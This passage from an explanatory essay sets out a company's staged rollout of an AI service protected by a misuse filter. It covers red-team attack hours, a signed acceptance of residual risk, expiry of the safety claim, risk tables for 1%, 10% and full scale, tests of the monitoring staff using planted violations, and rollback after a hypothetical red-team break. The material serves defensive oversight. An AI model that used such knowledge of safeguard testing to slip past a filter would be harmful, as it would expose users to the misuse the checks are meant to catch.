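| A named person accepted the residual doubt | An independent board member signed a page saying that a team with thousands of hours might succeed |
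| The conclusion has an expiry date | It lapses after six months, or earlier if engineers make a major change |

Having someone sign to accept the remaining doubts about a design gives little protection by itself. A named manager waived the restriction on *Challenger*'s O-rings six times, and the people above him never heard about it. The person who signs needs the power to delay the expansion, and should read the objections in the critics' own words.

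The company had originally said that its claim would expire whenever anyone changed the filter. That rule is too strict if engineers patch the filter often, as the imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does every 24 hours. The company therefore lets the claim cover small patches that pass tests against its collection of known attacks, but larger changes need testing by new attackers.

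### Expanding to 1%, 10% and 100%

Five hundred hours of test attacks is far less than the million hours attackers might spend once the service has ten million users. The test conditions also differ from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. So the company expands in steps of at least three months and looks for problems at each step.

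Suppose the service also has an undiscovered flaw that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year.

| Step | Users | Expected victims in three months | Chance that at least one person is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |

The company would probably miss this flaw at 1% of full scale. At 10%, it could discover the flaw after two or three people had suffered, instead of 25 at full scale, but only if someone noticed the harm and reported it. Before each expansion, the company therefore plants 20 violations in its own service and proceeds only if its monitoring staff catch at least 18.

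The steps give less protection against deliberate misuse, since one attacker who gets a dangerous answer can do as much damage at 1% access as at 100%. But fewer attackers will have accounts at 1%, provided the company doesn't sell early access. It should choose the first users at random from those who apply, because its longest-standing and friendliest customers are unlikely to attack the model and so would not test its safeguards. These steps don't work for a model that people can download.

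Before each step up in scale, the company writes down what will make it reverse that step. If a break of the claim is confirmed, the company returns the service to its previous size within a day. It can't expand the service while any serious finding is open, and managers may not change these rules during a step.

Three months at 1% and three at 10% will use up the six months for which the claim holds, so the company books a new group of attackers for the fifth month, before it opens the service to everyone. One attacker gets four full answers in 80 hours. The umpire confirms the break, and the service goes back to 1% while the engineers look for the cause.
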